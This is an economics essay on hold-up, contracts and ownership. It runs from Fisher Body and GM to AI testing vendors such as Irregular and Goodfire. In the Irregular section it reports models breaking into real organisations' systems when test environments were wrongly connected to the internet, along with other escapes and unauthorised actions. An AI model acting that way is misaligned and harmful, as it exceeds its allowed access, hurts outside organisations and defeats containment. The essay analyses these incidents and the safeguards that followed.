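Most early cars had open bodies made largely of wood. According to Klein and colleagues, production began shifting around 1919 to closed metal bodies, which required special stamping machines. That year GM signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher Body. Fisher could then build the stamping capacity without fearing that GM would threaten to take its orders elsewhere.

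That promise would have let Fisher overcharge GM, so the contract also limited the price. GM would pay Fisher's costs, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, or more than the average market price. Any dispute over price would go to compulsory arbitration.

Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than either company had expected. Suppose a body cost $100 in labour and materials. GM paid Fisher $117.60, and the extra $17.60 had to cover the cost of Fisher's plant. If Fisher made twice as many bodies in the same plant, the plant cost per body halved, but GM still paid the extra $17.60 for each one. GM thought the price was too high. It also wanted Fisher to build plants next to GM's assembly plants. According to the 1978 account, Fisher refused because such plants would have been of little use to any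 other customer. By 1924 GM found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of Fisher.

In later articles Benjamin Klein, the first of the three authors, added that Fisher had used wasteful, labour-intensive methods. Under the pricing rule, each dollar wasted on labour earned Fisher another 17.6 cents.

Klein and colleagues used the case to argue that companies tend to buy suppliers whose assets are highly specific to them. They reasoned that the more specific an asset is, the more a firm can gain from hold-up and the more it costs to prevent hold-up by contract, while the cost of running the asset inside one firm doesn't rise in the same way.

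### What the archives showed

In the early 1930s, Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article "The Nature of the Firm" started this field, considered and rejected hold-up as the reason for the merger. He thought contracts could usually deal with the threat. According to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), five independently written papers challenged the standard account in 2000.

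The claim about the plants was false. Coase, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, showed that Fisher had generally put its plants near GM's. Klein himself later counted 14 assembly plants that Fisher added between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near GM factories. Brooks, in *The holdup game*, finds no evidence that Fisher used wasteful methods and some evidence that it was notably efficient. The contract also required Fisher to use "the most modern, efficient and economical methods".

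Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber questioned whether Fisher's equipment was specific to GM, since closed bodies in the 1920s still had wooden frames under their metal skins. Klein replied that these bodies required far more specific equipment than the open ones they replaced. He later conceded that GM had bought and owned the most specific items, the tools and dies for its own models. GM had therefore removed much of the danger described in the 1978 article.

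Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues instead that GM wanted the merger mainly for the six Fisher brothers, who knew how to make closed bodies when GM didn't. GM tried at least twice to hire four of them. When that failed, it paid $27.6 million for 60% of their company, nearly three times what a rival group in Cleveland had offered to put into a new business with them. The brothers kept control through a voting trust, which could act only if all four trustees agreed. They also signed five-year employment contracts, and GM nearly lost them when those contracts ran out in 1924.

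Freeland points out that the voting trust expired on the same day as the employment contracts. After that, GM could have stopped any hold-up by voting its 60% of the shares. GM had also started paying the brothers in GM shares instead of a cut of Fisher's profits, so they had less reason to overcharge GM. They still owned part of Fisher, so some of that incentive remained.

Freeland argues that the Fisher brothers held up GM after the merger, as employees. GM owned the plants, but the people who made them valuable could still leave. In 1934 William du Pont, whose family company was a large GM shareholder, described the brothers' threat to leave together as "almost a hold up".

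### Klein's replies

Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, kept the conclusion but dated the hold-up later. He now argued that the contract had worked well until 1924 and broke down in 1925 and 1926, when GM's closed-body purchases roughly tripled. GM wanted a large new body plant beside its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, and GM had to pay for the extra transport and handling plus the usual 17.6% markup.

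GM and Fisher certainly disagreed over Flint. Alfred Sloan, who ran GM at the time, testified that the contract had become "burdensome" and that buying the rest of Fisher was "a must". But he testified nearly thirty years afterwards, in an antitrust case. Fisher also had good reasons to stay in Detroit, where it had its largest plant and important customers such as Chrysler. A plant in Flint would have had only a few years of guaranteed orders, after which GM could have held up Fisher. Klein accepts that Fisher's reluctance was understandable, but thinks it used the existing contract to make GM pay for a better deal.

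Klein also rejected Freeland's argument about the voting shares. GM could not legally use its majority to sacrifice the interests of Fisher's other shareholders, so its 60% stake did not let it rewrite the supply contract as it liked.

Coase called the Flint affair a normal business dispute. In 2006, according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he essentially accused Klein of making up the story to fit the theory. Klein responded with a third version, in which the hold-up took place in 1922. GM had asked for something the contract had not provided for, small body plants next to its Chevrolet factories. Fisher built them, but only after GM agreed to finance three of the six. The pricing formula stayed the same, so Fisher kept collecting a margin meant to cover capital that GM had partly supplied.

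This version explains why nobody can find any badly placed plants. Two well-informed parties should normally settle before they waste anything, so a hold-up may leave no trace except a better deal for one of them. But that also makes a hold-up very hard to prove. In his 2000 article, Klein had included GM-financed plants from the same years in his account of the period when the contract worked well.

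Brooks objects that the contract did not specify who should pay for such plants, so Fisher was not refusing to do something it had promised. GM also had the right to build its own bodies or buy them elsewhere if Fisher couldn't or wouldn't meet its orders. The minutes of a July 1922 meeting show an ordinary financial reason for the arrangement. The parties thought it better for GM to own the plants than for Fisher to issue more senior securities.

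The disagreement is now mostly about what counts as hold-up. Klein defines it as one party using the other's sunk investment to get a larger share when something unexpected happens that the contract doesn't cover, even if no one lies or breaks a promise. By that standard Fisher probably did hold up GM, but many other contract renegotiations would also count as hold-up. If hold-up means going back on what the parties had already agreed, the evidence against Fisher is weak. The same difficulty would arise if a developer asked for more control over publication after a vendor had built its tooling, because an outsider who had not seen the original agreement could not tell whether the developer was going back on it or filling a gap.

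### Evidence from other industries

The general theory has better support than its most famous example. Klein quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who called the evidence linking specific investments to vertical integration "one of the great success stories" of the economics of industry. That evidence comes from many studies, so it depends little on any one case. The evidence doesn't show that hold-up is the main reason for most mergers, a claim Coase doubted.

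Specific investments also seem to affect the length of contracts. In 1987 Paul Joskow published a study of nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, all in force in 1979. Some power stations stand next to a single mine, and neither is worth much without the other. Joskow found that buyers and sellers signed longer contracts when such investments were more important. A vendor that builds tooling for one developer should likewise want an agreement covering several future models.

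### How a vendor can hold up a developer

A developer also sinks money into a vendor. It has to vet the vendor's staff, set up secure access and have its own engineers explain its systems. It loses most of that money if the vendor leaves.

Suppose two identical vendors are idle, so A can hire either for 2, and clearing and onboarding a vendor costs A another 1. Once A has onboarded the first vendor, switching to the second would cost 2 for the work plus another 1 for clearing and onboarding. A's outside option therefore falls from 8 to 7, and the price rises to (10 − 7 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. If the launch is too close for A to onboard anyone else, A's only fallback is in-house testing worth 4, and the price is 4, the same as if the second vendor didn't exist.

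Williamson called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". Vendors that expect it will compete hard for the first contract and may even offer to work at a loss. Linda DeAngelo described the same pattern in financial auditing in 1981. Because changing auditors is costly, the incumbent can earn client-specific quasi-rents in later years, and firms bid below cost for the first audit to get them. An auditor that upsets its client could lose those quasi-rents, and this risk threatens its independence.

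A specific investment can therefore strengthen the party that makes it, because sunk assets can deter rivals from entering. Nicita and Vatiero argue in *The 'fundamental Transformation' Reconsidered* that theorists of hold-up have largely ignored this effect. A vendor that has already built A's tooling can underbid any newcomer that still has to spend 3. Although the vendor can't sell the tooling to anyone else, A can't easily get it from another vendor. Who gains more depends on whether A needs the tooling again.

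### Too few buyers, even for reusable tools

In the standard theory, a supplier can protect itself by building assets that any client could use. Lewin-Solomons (2004), in *Market-induced Asset Specificity*, notes that suppliers often feel vulnerable even when their assets are generic, and especially when they are short-lived. Neither would be expected if hold-up came only from long-lived, specialised equipment. She argues that market structure can also leave a supplier exposed.

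In the running example, the tooling was worth building when it raised the value of the vendor's other job from 2 to 4, which requires a second developer that wants it. Suppose the tooling would work well on developer B's model, but B has just hired someone else or decided to test in-house. The vendor's outside option is still 2, the price is still 6.5, and the vendor won't build. If there were hundreds of developers, one of them would probably be looking for a vendor, but with only four or five, there may be none for months, and a set of test questions may be out of date by then.

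The evidence on this point is mixed. American chicken farmers often raise birds under contract for a few large processors, in buildings that have few other uses. Leegomonchai's *Three Essays on The Problem of Hold-up in Broiler Industry* found that the processors' market power did not affect how much the farmers invested. But in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, farmers invested more in chicken houses where more potential buyers were nearby.

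### Whether competition cures hold-up

*Does Competition Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (Felli and Roberts, 2015) studies a market in which buyers and sellers invest before they find partners. Buyers outnumber sellers and bid against one another, and each seller can serve only one buyer. Better buyers gain more from matching with better sellers.

The winning buyer has to pay only slightly more than the runner-up would. If the buyer makes itself more productive, it doesn't have to raise its bid, so it keeps the whole benefit. Felli and Roberts prove that buyers therefore invest efficiently, given the partner they end up with. But a seller gets only what the runner-up is willing to pay, so it invests as if it were going to work for the runner-up. It therefore invests less than would be best for the buyer it actually serves.

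In the running example, B will bid at most 5, so a vendor with one team can get about 5 from A. Tooling that works only for A doesn't change B's bid, so the vendor gains nothing by building it. When the vendor bargained with A alone, the same tooling brought in an extra 2.5. If the tooling also raised the value of an assessment to B by 4, B would bid up to 9, and the vendor would earn an extra 4 for its outlay of 3. Competition between developers therefore rewards only tools that several of them can use.

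Felli and Roberts also find that under fairly standard assumptions the total loss is small, no larger than one seller's underinvestment could cause. But it can be much larger if investments on the two sides depend strongly on each other. The buyer that expects to end up without a partner doesn't invest. The weakest seller's price depends on that buyer, so the seller doesn't invest either. That discourages the buyer it would have served, and so on up the market until no one invests.

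These results depend on who competes for whom. Suppose two vendors compete for A's contract and only one has built the tooling. A can still buy an ordinary assessment from the other for 2, which leaves it with 8, so the better-equipped vendor can charge almost 7 and still win. The tooling lets that vendor raise its price from 2 to about 7, and this increase is the full value the tooling adds, so it was well worth building. A vendor with a close rival may therefore have more reason to invest than one that A can't replace, provided that the vendors name their own prices and A doesn't haggle further.

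A developer may even want to pay for such competition. In *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) model a single buyer whose potential suppliers decide whether to enter. If entry is cheap enough, several suppliers enter, sometimes because the buyer sponsors them, and competition between them removes the bargaining problems. Otherwise only one supplier enters. Entry is unlikely to be cheap for tests that require rare skills and security clearances.

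### Contracts and reputation

Contracts can prevent some hold-ups but may make others possible. GM's promise to buy only from Fisher protected Fisher's investment but later weakened GM's position in the dispute over new plants. A developer that guarantees a vendor three years of exclusive work would take a similar risk. The developer could limit that risk by keeping the right to go elsewhere if the vendor can't meet an order, as GM did, or by paying for and owning the tooling specific to its tests.

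A longer contract does not always prevent hold-up. In a 1996 article quoted at length in Peter Klein's *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009), Benjamin Klein argues that companies leave gaps in contracts on purpose. Planning for every possibility is expensive, and much of the effort goes into getting a larger share of the surplus rather than increasing it. One party can also use the written terms against the other later. If a contract gives a vendor access for the first three weeks of June and the model is a month late, the developer could insist on the literal terms and leave the vendor with nothing to test.

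Companies therefore also rely on their partners' fear of losing future business. Suppose A promises to pay 8 for an assessment with tooling, and every new AI model needs new tooling. Once the vendor has built it, A can save 1.5 by forcing the price down to 6.5. But if the vendor then refuses to build tooling for A again, A's gain from each later assessment falls from 3 to 2. If A expects at least two more assessments and cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it does better by keeping its promise.

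Benjamin Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions under which both parties prefer to keep their word. Hold-ups happen when something unexpected pushes the relationship outside that range. If A suddenly decided to do all its testing in-house after one more model, it would lose only 1 in future gains by cheating the vendor and would save 1.5 now. Klein thinks the boom in closed cars pushed Fisher outside the range in the same way. A known end date is even more damaging. If both parties know which assessment will be the last, the vendor won't trust A's promise for that one, and A then has less to lose by cheating on the one before.

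Klein and colleagues add that a buyer can keep a supplier honest by paying it more than the work costs, so that the supplier would lose that extra income if the buyer dropped it. This could help with red-teaming, where the developer can't easily tell a careful search from a careless one. But a generous fee also gives the vendor a reason not to report anything that might end the relationship, and readers may trust its report less.

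A developer has more to lose from cheating a vendor if other vendors hear of it, because the market is small and the few others may then demand payment in advance. But confidential contracts make it hard for vendors to share such news, and a vendor that depends on a handful of developers may not want to complain in public.

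## Irregular: one testing firm, four developers

A vendor with few possible clients has good reason to protect its reputation. In 2026 Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, made a serious mistake that affected four frontier developers. No client has publicly left. This could mean Irregular has a lot of bargaining power, but other explanations fit the public facts about as well.

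### The firm and its clients

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who had worked at IBM and Google, founded the firm in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models*, they approached the leading AI companies that year and offered to help with difficult security problems before charging anything. Economists would expect such an offer from a vendor that hopes to become hard to replace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later personally signed its contract with the firm.

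Irregular sells access to a testing platform and a library of challenges. In one type of challenge, the model has to reach a goal inside a simulated computer network. Irregular hides a random string, called a flag, in the network, and a run counts as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands or output, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The firm writes most of the challenges itself because a model may have memorised the answers to public ones.

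Before a launch, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other model for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this.

Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the British government. Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* put its revenue in late 2025 at millions of dollars a year, most of it from developers such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The article estimated that only about ten companies, perhaps fewer, were potential buyers. The fees are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much Irregular would lose if one developer left, but with so few large clients, the loss would probably be significant.

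Irregular has money to fall back on. It made a profit in 2025 and announced that September that it had raised $80 million. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, first $30 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia, then about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint and others. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular, confirmed that the financing closed. The deal valued Irregular at $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026).

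Irregular had only 25 employees at the time, and Lahav told Ynetnews that the money would last a long time. A vendor in that position can afford to turn down a poor offer, and in the bargaining models this patience gives it a larger share of the surplus.

### The fault and its disclosure

Developers had told their models that Irregular's tests had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected by mistake, and several models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Only Google's incidents happened in May, although Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates them all to that month. Anthropic's earliest case is from January, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates Meta's to early July.

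Anthropic discovered the problem after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in Irregular's environments and told the firm on 27 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, the one from January.

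Irregular then informed other clients. It told OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), and Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Anthropic publicly disclosed its case on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta a few days later. Google confirmed its case only in mid-September, although Irregular says it had told the developers concerned in late July.

Irregular did not name Google in the meantime. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that a spokesperson had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Later that month the firm published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and explained that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not yet made any.

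The public therefore learned about the fourth developer when that developer was ready. This suggests that clients have a lot of control over what a vendor publishes, even about the vendor's own mistakes. But Irregular also had its own reasons to keep the list short, and its contracts are secret, so it is hard to say how much of the omission was the clients' choice.

Critics wanted more detail from Irregular, which never gave a total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different ones. The difference matters to clients because they could drop a bad scenario,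 but a bad network setting could affect the whole library.

### What the clients did next

OpenAI said in August that it would continue its partnership with Irregular and contribute to the firm's planned white paper on safer testing. Anthropic thanked Irregular for its help and said it looked forward to working with the firm further on security. Meta had not announced any change to its work with Irregular either when Calcalist wrote about the firm in August.

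Nevo gave a more positive account in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026). He said that Irregular had lost no clients, that its work with the leading developers had deepened, and that they wanted it to lead joint research on what to do next. The firm had doubled in a year to 50 employees.

As a co-founder, Nevo has an obvious interest in saying this, and one of his claims needs a correction. He said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", which suggests that they are new clients. But Irregular already had revenue from OpenAI in September 2025, and *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which Irregular published at about the same time, mentions that Google DeepMind researchers had used its platform. He may have meant that the contracts had become larger.

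The clients did take steps that hurt Irregular. Anthropic stopped all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had restarted them on new terms, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers must now check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, state in each prompt what is off limits, and monitor every run so they can stop it.

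Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept these terms, so vendors that had done nothing wrong also had to comply. Anthropic could stop buying for a month and then resume on conditions it wrote. This is good evidence of a buyer's power over the terms of access, but not over the fee. Outsiders also don't know who pays for the extra work.

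Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a better way to contain them. The firm also promised more manual review and a team to challenge its security assumptions.

No client has announced that it hired a second cyber-testing firm because of the incidents. Some already had alternatives. The UK's AI Security Institute runs cyber tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gray Swan also attacks leading models before release. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of what went wrong, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR is not taking over Irregular's tests.

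Investors seemed unworried. On 23 September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Irregular was raising money at more than three times its earlier valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not final, and no public report of its closing appears to have been made by early December, so the $1.5 billion is best read as a valuation under discussion.

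### Why the clients stayed

Suppose the fault makes an assessment worth 8 to developer A instead of 10, because A now has to supervise the vendor more closely. In-house testing is still worth 4 to A, and the vendor's other job is worth 2. If there is no other vendor, A and the vendor still have a surplus of 2 to divide, so A stays and the price falls from 4 to 3.

If an identical vendor with a clean record is idle, A could hire it for 2. Onboarding costs 1, as before, so A would get 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 by switching. The old vendor could offer A at most 8 − 2 = 6, so A would leave. A would stay only if switching cost at least 2.

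| Situation | Price before the fault | Price after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No other vendor | 4 | 3 |
| Another idle vendor, switching costs 1 | 2.5 | A leaves |
| Another idle vendor, switching costs 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| No other vendor, A thinks the fault was partly its own and still values an assessment at 10 | 4 | 4 |
| No other vendor, more dangerous models add 4 to the value of an outside assessment | 4 | 5 |

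A stays in four of the five cases, so a client's decision to stay is weak evidence about bargaining power. The change in the fee would be more informative, but it is secret.

Some evidence suggests that good substitutes are scarce. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone, and industry executives described Irregular to Calcalist as a key infrastructure provider for testing advanced models. But Anthropic also has its own cyber tests, uses public benchmarks, and went for weeks without any outside cyber tests of its unreleased models.

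The alternatives to Irregular had also had accidents. In late July the AI Security Institute found 19 events in its own tests in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what the institute had authorised. It had deliberately given those models internet access. OpenAI's separate incident in July also involved a containment failure. A developer that wanted to leave Irregular for a safer tester would have struggled to find one with a clearly better record.

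Switching costs probably mattered too, at least for a while. A replacement firm would need simulated networks, approved staff and a working connection to the developer's model before starting a test that may have to be finished in three days. The developer would also want to compare its new model with older ones, but another firm could retest those if they were still available.

The investigation gave clients a more immediate reason to stay. OpenAI was still relying on Irregular's audit to find out what had happened in the firm's environment, and leaving would have made that harder. This reason disappears once the investigation is over, so contract renewals in 2027 would be more informative than the fact that the clients stayed in August.

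Shared responsibility is the best-documented explanation, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between it and Irregular. Its prompt had told the models that they had no connection, and it admitted that both companies could have checked the environment and the logs more carefully. According to Globes, Irregular blamed both its own incorrect setting and the way its customers' software was set up. Replacing Irregular would not have fixed Anthropic's part of the problem.

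This explanation fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI described the cause as a misconfiguration in the testing environment and did not say that it was partly to blame, yet it also stayed. One possible reason is that, while legal liability is unsettled, a public quarrel about who was at fault could hurt both sides. Martin asked Irregular and three of its clients whether the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none answered.

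The developers' hurry may also have contributed to the mistake. Lahav cited time pressure when he discussed the error at a conference in November. If the turnaround was 48 to 72 hours because of launch dates, the developers' bargaining power may have made the tests less careful.

Growing demand explains the valuation better than it explains the clients' loyalty. Investors were paying high prices across the industry. Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) reported in October that they had invested heavily in young firms building defences against AI-driven attacks. Stanciuc's *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (2026) reported in December on a firm that tests its customers' defences the way an attacker would. Thrive co-led that investment too.

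A firm that earns millions of dollars a year from a handful of developers is hard to value at $1.5 billion unless investors expect many more customers. Nevo told Ynetnews that fewer than 20 organisations had the problems Irregular works on, but that the number would grow to 200 and then 20,000. Investors who believe this could pay a high price for Irregular even if they think its current clients negotiate terms that favour themselves. New customers would improve the firm's bargaining position with those clients only once they gave its staff other well-paid work.

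My best guess would be worth little without the contracts, but the public record favours some explanations over others.

 Shared responsibility and the lack of a clearly safer tester probably explain most of the clients' behaviour in August. Several kinds of evidence would help to test this:

- Fees before and after the incidents would show whether clients got a discount for the fault. If vendors with clean records also raised their fees, growing demand would be the likelier cause of any increase.
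- If developers paid for part of the new safeguards, that would support shared responsibility.
- If developers kept Irregular for existing tests but gave new kinds of work to others, switching costs would be the better explanation.
- If clients left soon after a capable new vendor appeared, they had probably stayed for lack of a substitute.

### Investors on both sides

Some of Irregular's investors also have ties to its clients. Sequoia has invested in both Irregular and OpenAI. Thrive, which led OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, will also become an investor in Irregular if their reported deal closes. Assaf Rappaport, who invested in Irregular in 2025, ran Wiz, a security company bought by Google, another Irregular client.

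An investor with shares in both OpenAI and Irregular cares less about the testing fee, because a gain on one holding is partly offset by a loss on the other. It may care more about the findings. OpenAI is worth hundreds of times as much as Irregular, so even a small stake in OpenAI could be worth more than a large stake in Irregular. The investor could therefore lose more from a damaging test result than it would gain from Irregular's reputation for toughness.

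There is no public evidence that any investor has tried to influence Irregular's tests or its dealings with clients. The overlap still matters to readers who rely on the firm's independence, and a list of paying clients would not reveal it.

### One test environment, several clients

Irregular began with separate research projects and later turned them into a product called Voyager. Reusing work across clients protects a vendor from hold-up. If Anthropic demanded a lower fee after Irregular had built a simulated company network, Irregular could still use it to test OpenAI's models.

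The same reuse meant that one fault could reach every client. Suppose each test environment has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four developers use separate environments and the faults are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one developer is affected and a 0.01% chance that all four are. If they share one environment, both chances are 10%. The expected number of affected developers is 0.4 in either case, but a serious fault in a shared environment affects all four at once.

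Sharing can also make faults less likely, because a vendor can spend more on checking one environment than on checking each of four. And when one client finds a problem, the others benefit, as when Anthropic's review in July led to the discovery of the other developers' cases.

But each client also has less reason to check. Suppose a thorough check costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of four developers. Together they gain 4, so the check is worthwhile, but no developer will pay for it alone. Irregular could do the check and charge for it, though clients would struggle to tell whether the firm had done it well.

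A small random check would probably have missed the problem. The incidents Anthropic first reported involved 6 of its 141,006 runs, so a client that examined a random 1% of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

Giving each client a separate copy of the environment would not necessarily prevent shared errors. Copies like METR's keep one developer's secrets from another, but a wrong network setting in the original will be in every copy. Preventing shared errors would require environments that different people had designed or checked.

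The clients' new demands could also make Irregular's tools less reusable. The firm can build safeguards once and spread the cost if all four developers accept the same ones. But if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each insist on a different kind of monitor or sandbox, parts of the platform will each work for only one client, and Irregular will again be exposed to hold-up on those parts.

A developer can limit its own exposure by using a second vendor with an independently built environment. This would also give it a better outside option in negotiations with the first. But it would have to pay for two sets of simulated networks, and each vendor would spread the cost of making its environment safe over less work.

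## Goodfire and Scale AI: a developer as owner or would-be owner

A developer that depends on one testing firm could buy it. That would end any hold-up over tooling, because the developer could order the tooling and pay for it. But testing firms usually work for several developers, and the others may leave once a competitor owns the firm. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the testing firm Goodfire in 2026 and held talks with it. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and some of Scale's other big customers pulled back.

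### What ownership changes

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the standard theory of ownership in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. The theory starts from the premise that contracts are incomplete. If a contract does not cover whether a vendor may use some test software for a second client, for example, the software's owner decides. A firm that buys its supplier gets these rights to decide, called residual control rights, which the supplier would keep under a supply contract.

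Ownership also affects how much each side invests. If the two sides split the surplus equally, a party that invests gains

(increase in the deal's value + increase in the party's own outside option) / 2

An owner keeps the asset if the talks fail, so its investments often improve its outside option as well as the deal. A party that would lose the asset gets only half of the value its investments add to the deal.

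In the running example, the tooling costs 3 and adds 5 to the value of developer A's assessment. A vendor that owns the tooling and could also use it elsewhere gains 3.5, as before, and builds it. If A instead owns whatever the vendor's staff build, the staff can't take the tooling with them if they quit. They then gain only 5 / 2 = 2.5, less than the tooling costs, so they won't build it on their own initiative.

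A, by contrast, has more incentive to invest if it owns the test software. Suppose A could spend 3 on preparing its systems for tests, which would also add 5 to the value of an assessment. If the vendor owns the software, A's preparations are useless without the vendor, and A gains 2.5, which is less than the cost. If A owned the software, it could have other staff run the tests, though less well, and the preparations might still raise A's outside option by 3. A would then gain (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, which is more than the cost.

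| Owner of the testing assets | Staff's gain from tooling, before its cost of 3 | A's gain from preparation, before its cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Developer A | 2.5 | 4 |

Under the theory, ownership should therefore go to the side whose investments matter more. Grossman and Hart applied this to insurance, where either the company or the agent can own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list has more reason to look after the clients, and looking after them matters most in the kinds of insurance where clients switch easily. Grossman and Hart argued that this is why agents own the list more often in fire and casualty insurance than in life insurance.

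A purchase still solves the original tooling problem, but A can't order a test that nobody has thought of yet. Good red-teaming depends heavily on thinking of new tests, and A might not notice if its new employees thought of fewer.

Hart and Moore added that two assets should have the same owner if each is useless without the other, and separate owners if they work just as well apart. An adapter for A's private interface is useless without A's model, so A should probably own it, as General Motors owned the dies for its cars. A has no such reason to own a set of biology questions that works on every developer's model.

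The theory has some support outside the textbook examples. A 2010 study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues found that manufacturers were more likely to own production in a supplying industry if their own industry spent heavily on research, and less likely if the supplying industry did. Vendors design many of the new tests for AI models, which is a reason to leave the vendors independent.

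But the theory's predictions depend on how the parties bargain. In 1998 David de Meza and Ben Lockwood studied bargaining in which a party's alternative affects the deal only if that party would actually take it. A vendor with a very good alternative job then gets exactly what that job pays, so it gains nothing by making the deal more valuable. Taking assets away from the vendor can worsen its alternative, so that it shares the gains again and has a reason to invest. For tests tied to a launch date, Grossman and Hart's version is probably the better guide.

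### The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

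The talks reportedly ended partly because Goodfire's executives saw more upside in selling to several developers than in belonging to one.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* confirms that the company works with Goodfire, which it names as one of four organisations in its pilot of embedded assessments. The acquisition talks, the price and the reason the talks ended come from press reports. Other coverage adds little independent support. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026), for instance, attributes the talks and the price to The Information. Exploring a purchase also falls short of making an offer, and there is no public evidence that Goodfire turned down a formal bid.

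If the reported price is right, OpenAI was considering paying at least four times what investors had thought Goodfire was worth earlier that year. Goodfire had raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Its owners would do better to stay independent only if they expected the firm to be worth more than $5 billion on its own, or cared about something besides money. A one-in-four chance of becoming a $20 billion company would be worth about that much, ignoring the wait and the risk.

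The price doesn't show that Goodfire would have had the stronger bargaining position in an ordinary testing contract. OpenAI was investigating an embarrassing failure and was probably impatient, which weakens a buyer. It may also have wanted particular people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Buying Goodfire would not have given OpenAI ownership of what Cammarata knows, just as GM's shares in Fisher Body did not stop the Fisher brothers from threatening to leave.

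Goodfire's methods seem useful to more than one developer. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training materials to predict changes in a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and test fixes. Ai2 publishes everything Goodfire needed for this, but a frontier developer would have to share its model's internals, and perhaps its training data, privately. Anthropic might let a firm owned by OpenAI put questions to a released model, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving that firm the model itself.

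Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome, since it had invested in Goodfire. Longterm Wiki calls this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In a sale to OpenAI, Anthropic would have been paid for its shares but would probably have lost a supplier. Whether Anthropic tried to influence the decision is not public.

### What the buyer's price has to cover

Suppose a vendor has four teams, each of which could otherwise do a job worth 2. Developer A and three rivals each value an assessment at 10 and in-house tests at 4. Each developer pays 4, so the vendor earns 16.

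If A buys the vendor, it can order the tooling for its own model, for a net gain of 2. But if A's three rivals all leave, the vendor loses 12 in revenue. The vendor's owners could earn 16 by staying independent, 12 of it from those rivals, so they won't sell for less than 16.

The owners want 16, which is more than owning the vendor is worth to A. As an ordinary client, A pays 4 for an assessment worth 10, so it gains 6. As the owner, it gains 15 − 3 = 12 from an assessment with tooling. If the other three teams have no other work, owning the vendor is worth at most 6 more to A than being a client. If those teams can find other jobs worth 2 each, it is worth up to 12 more.

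| Rivals that leave | Joint gain from the purchase if their teams find other jobs | Joint gain from the purchase if their teams sit idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
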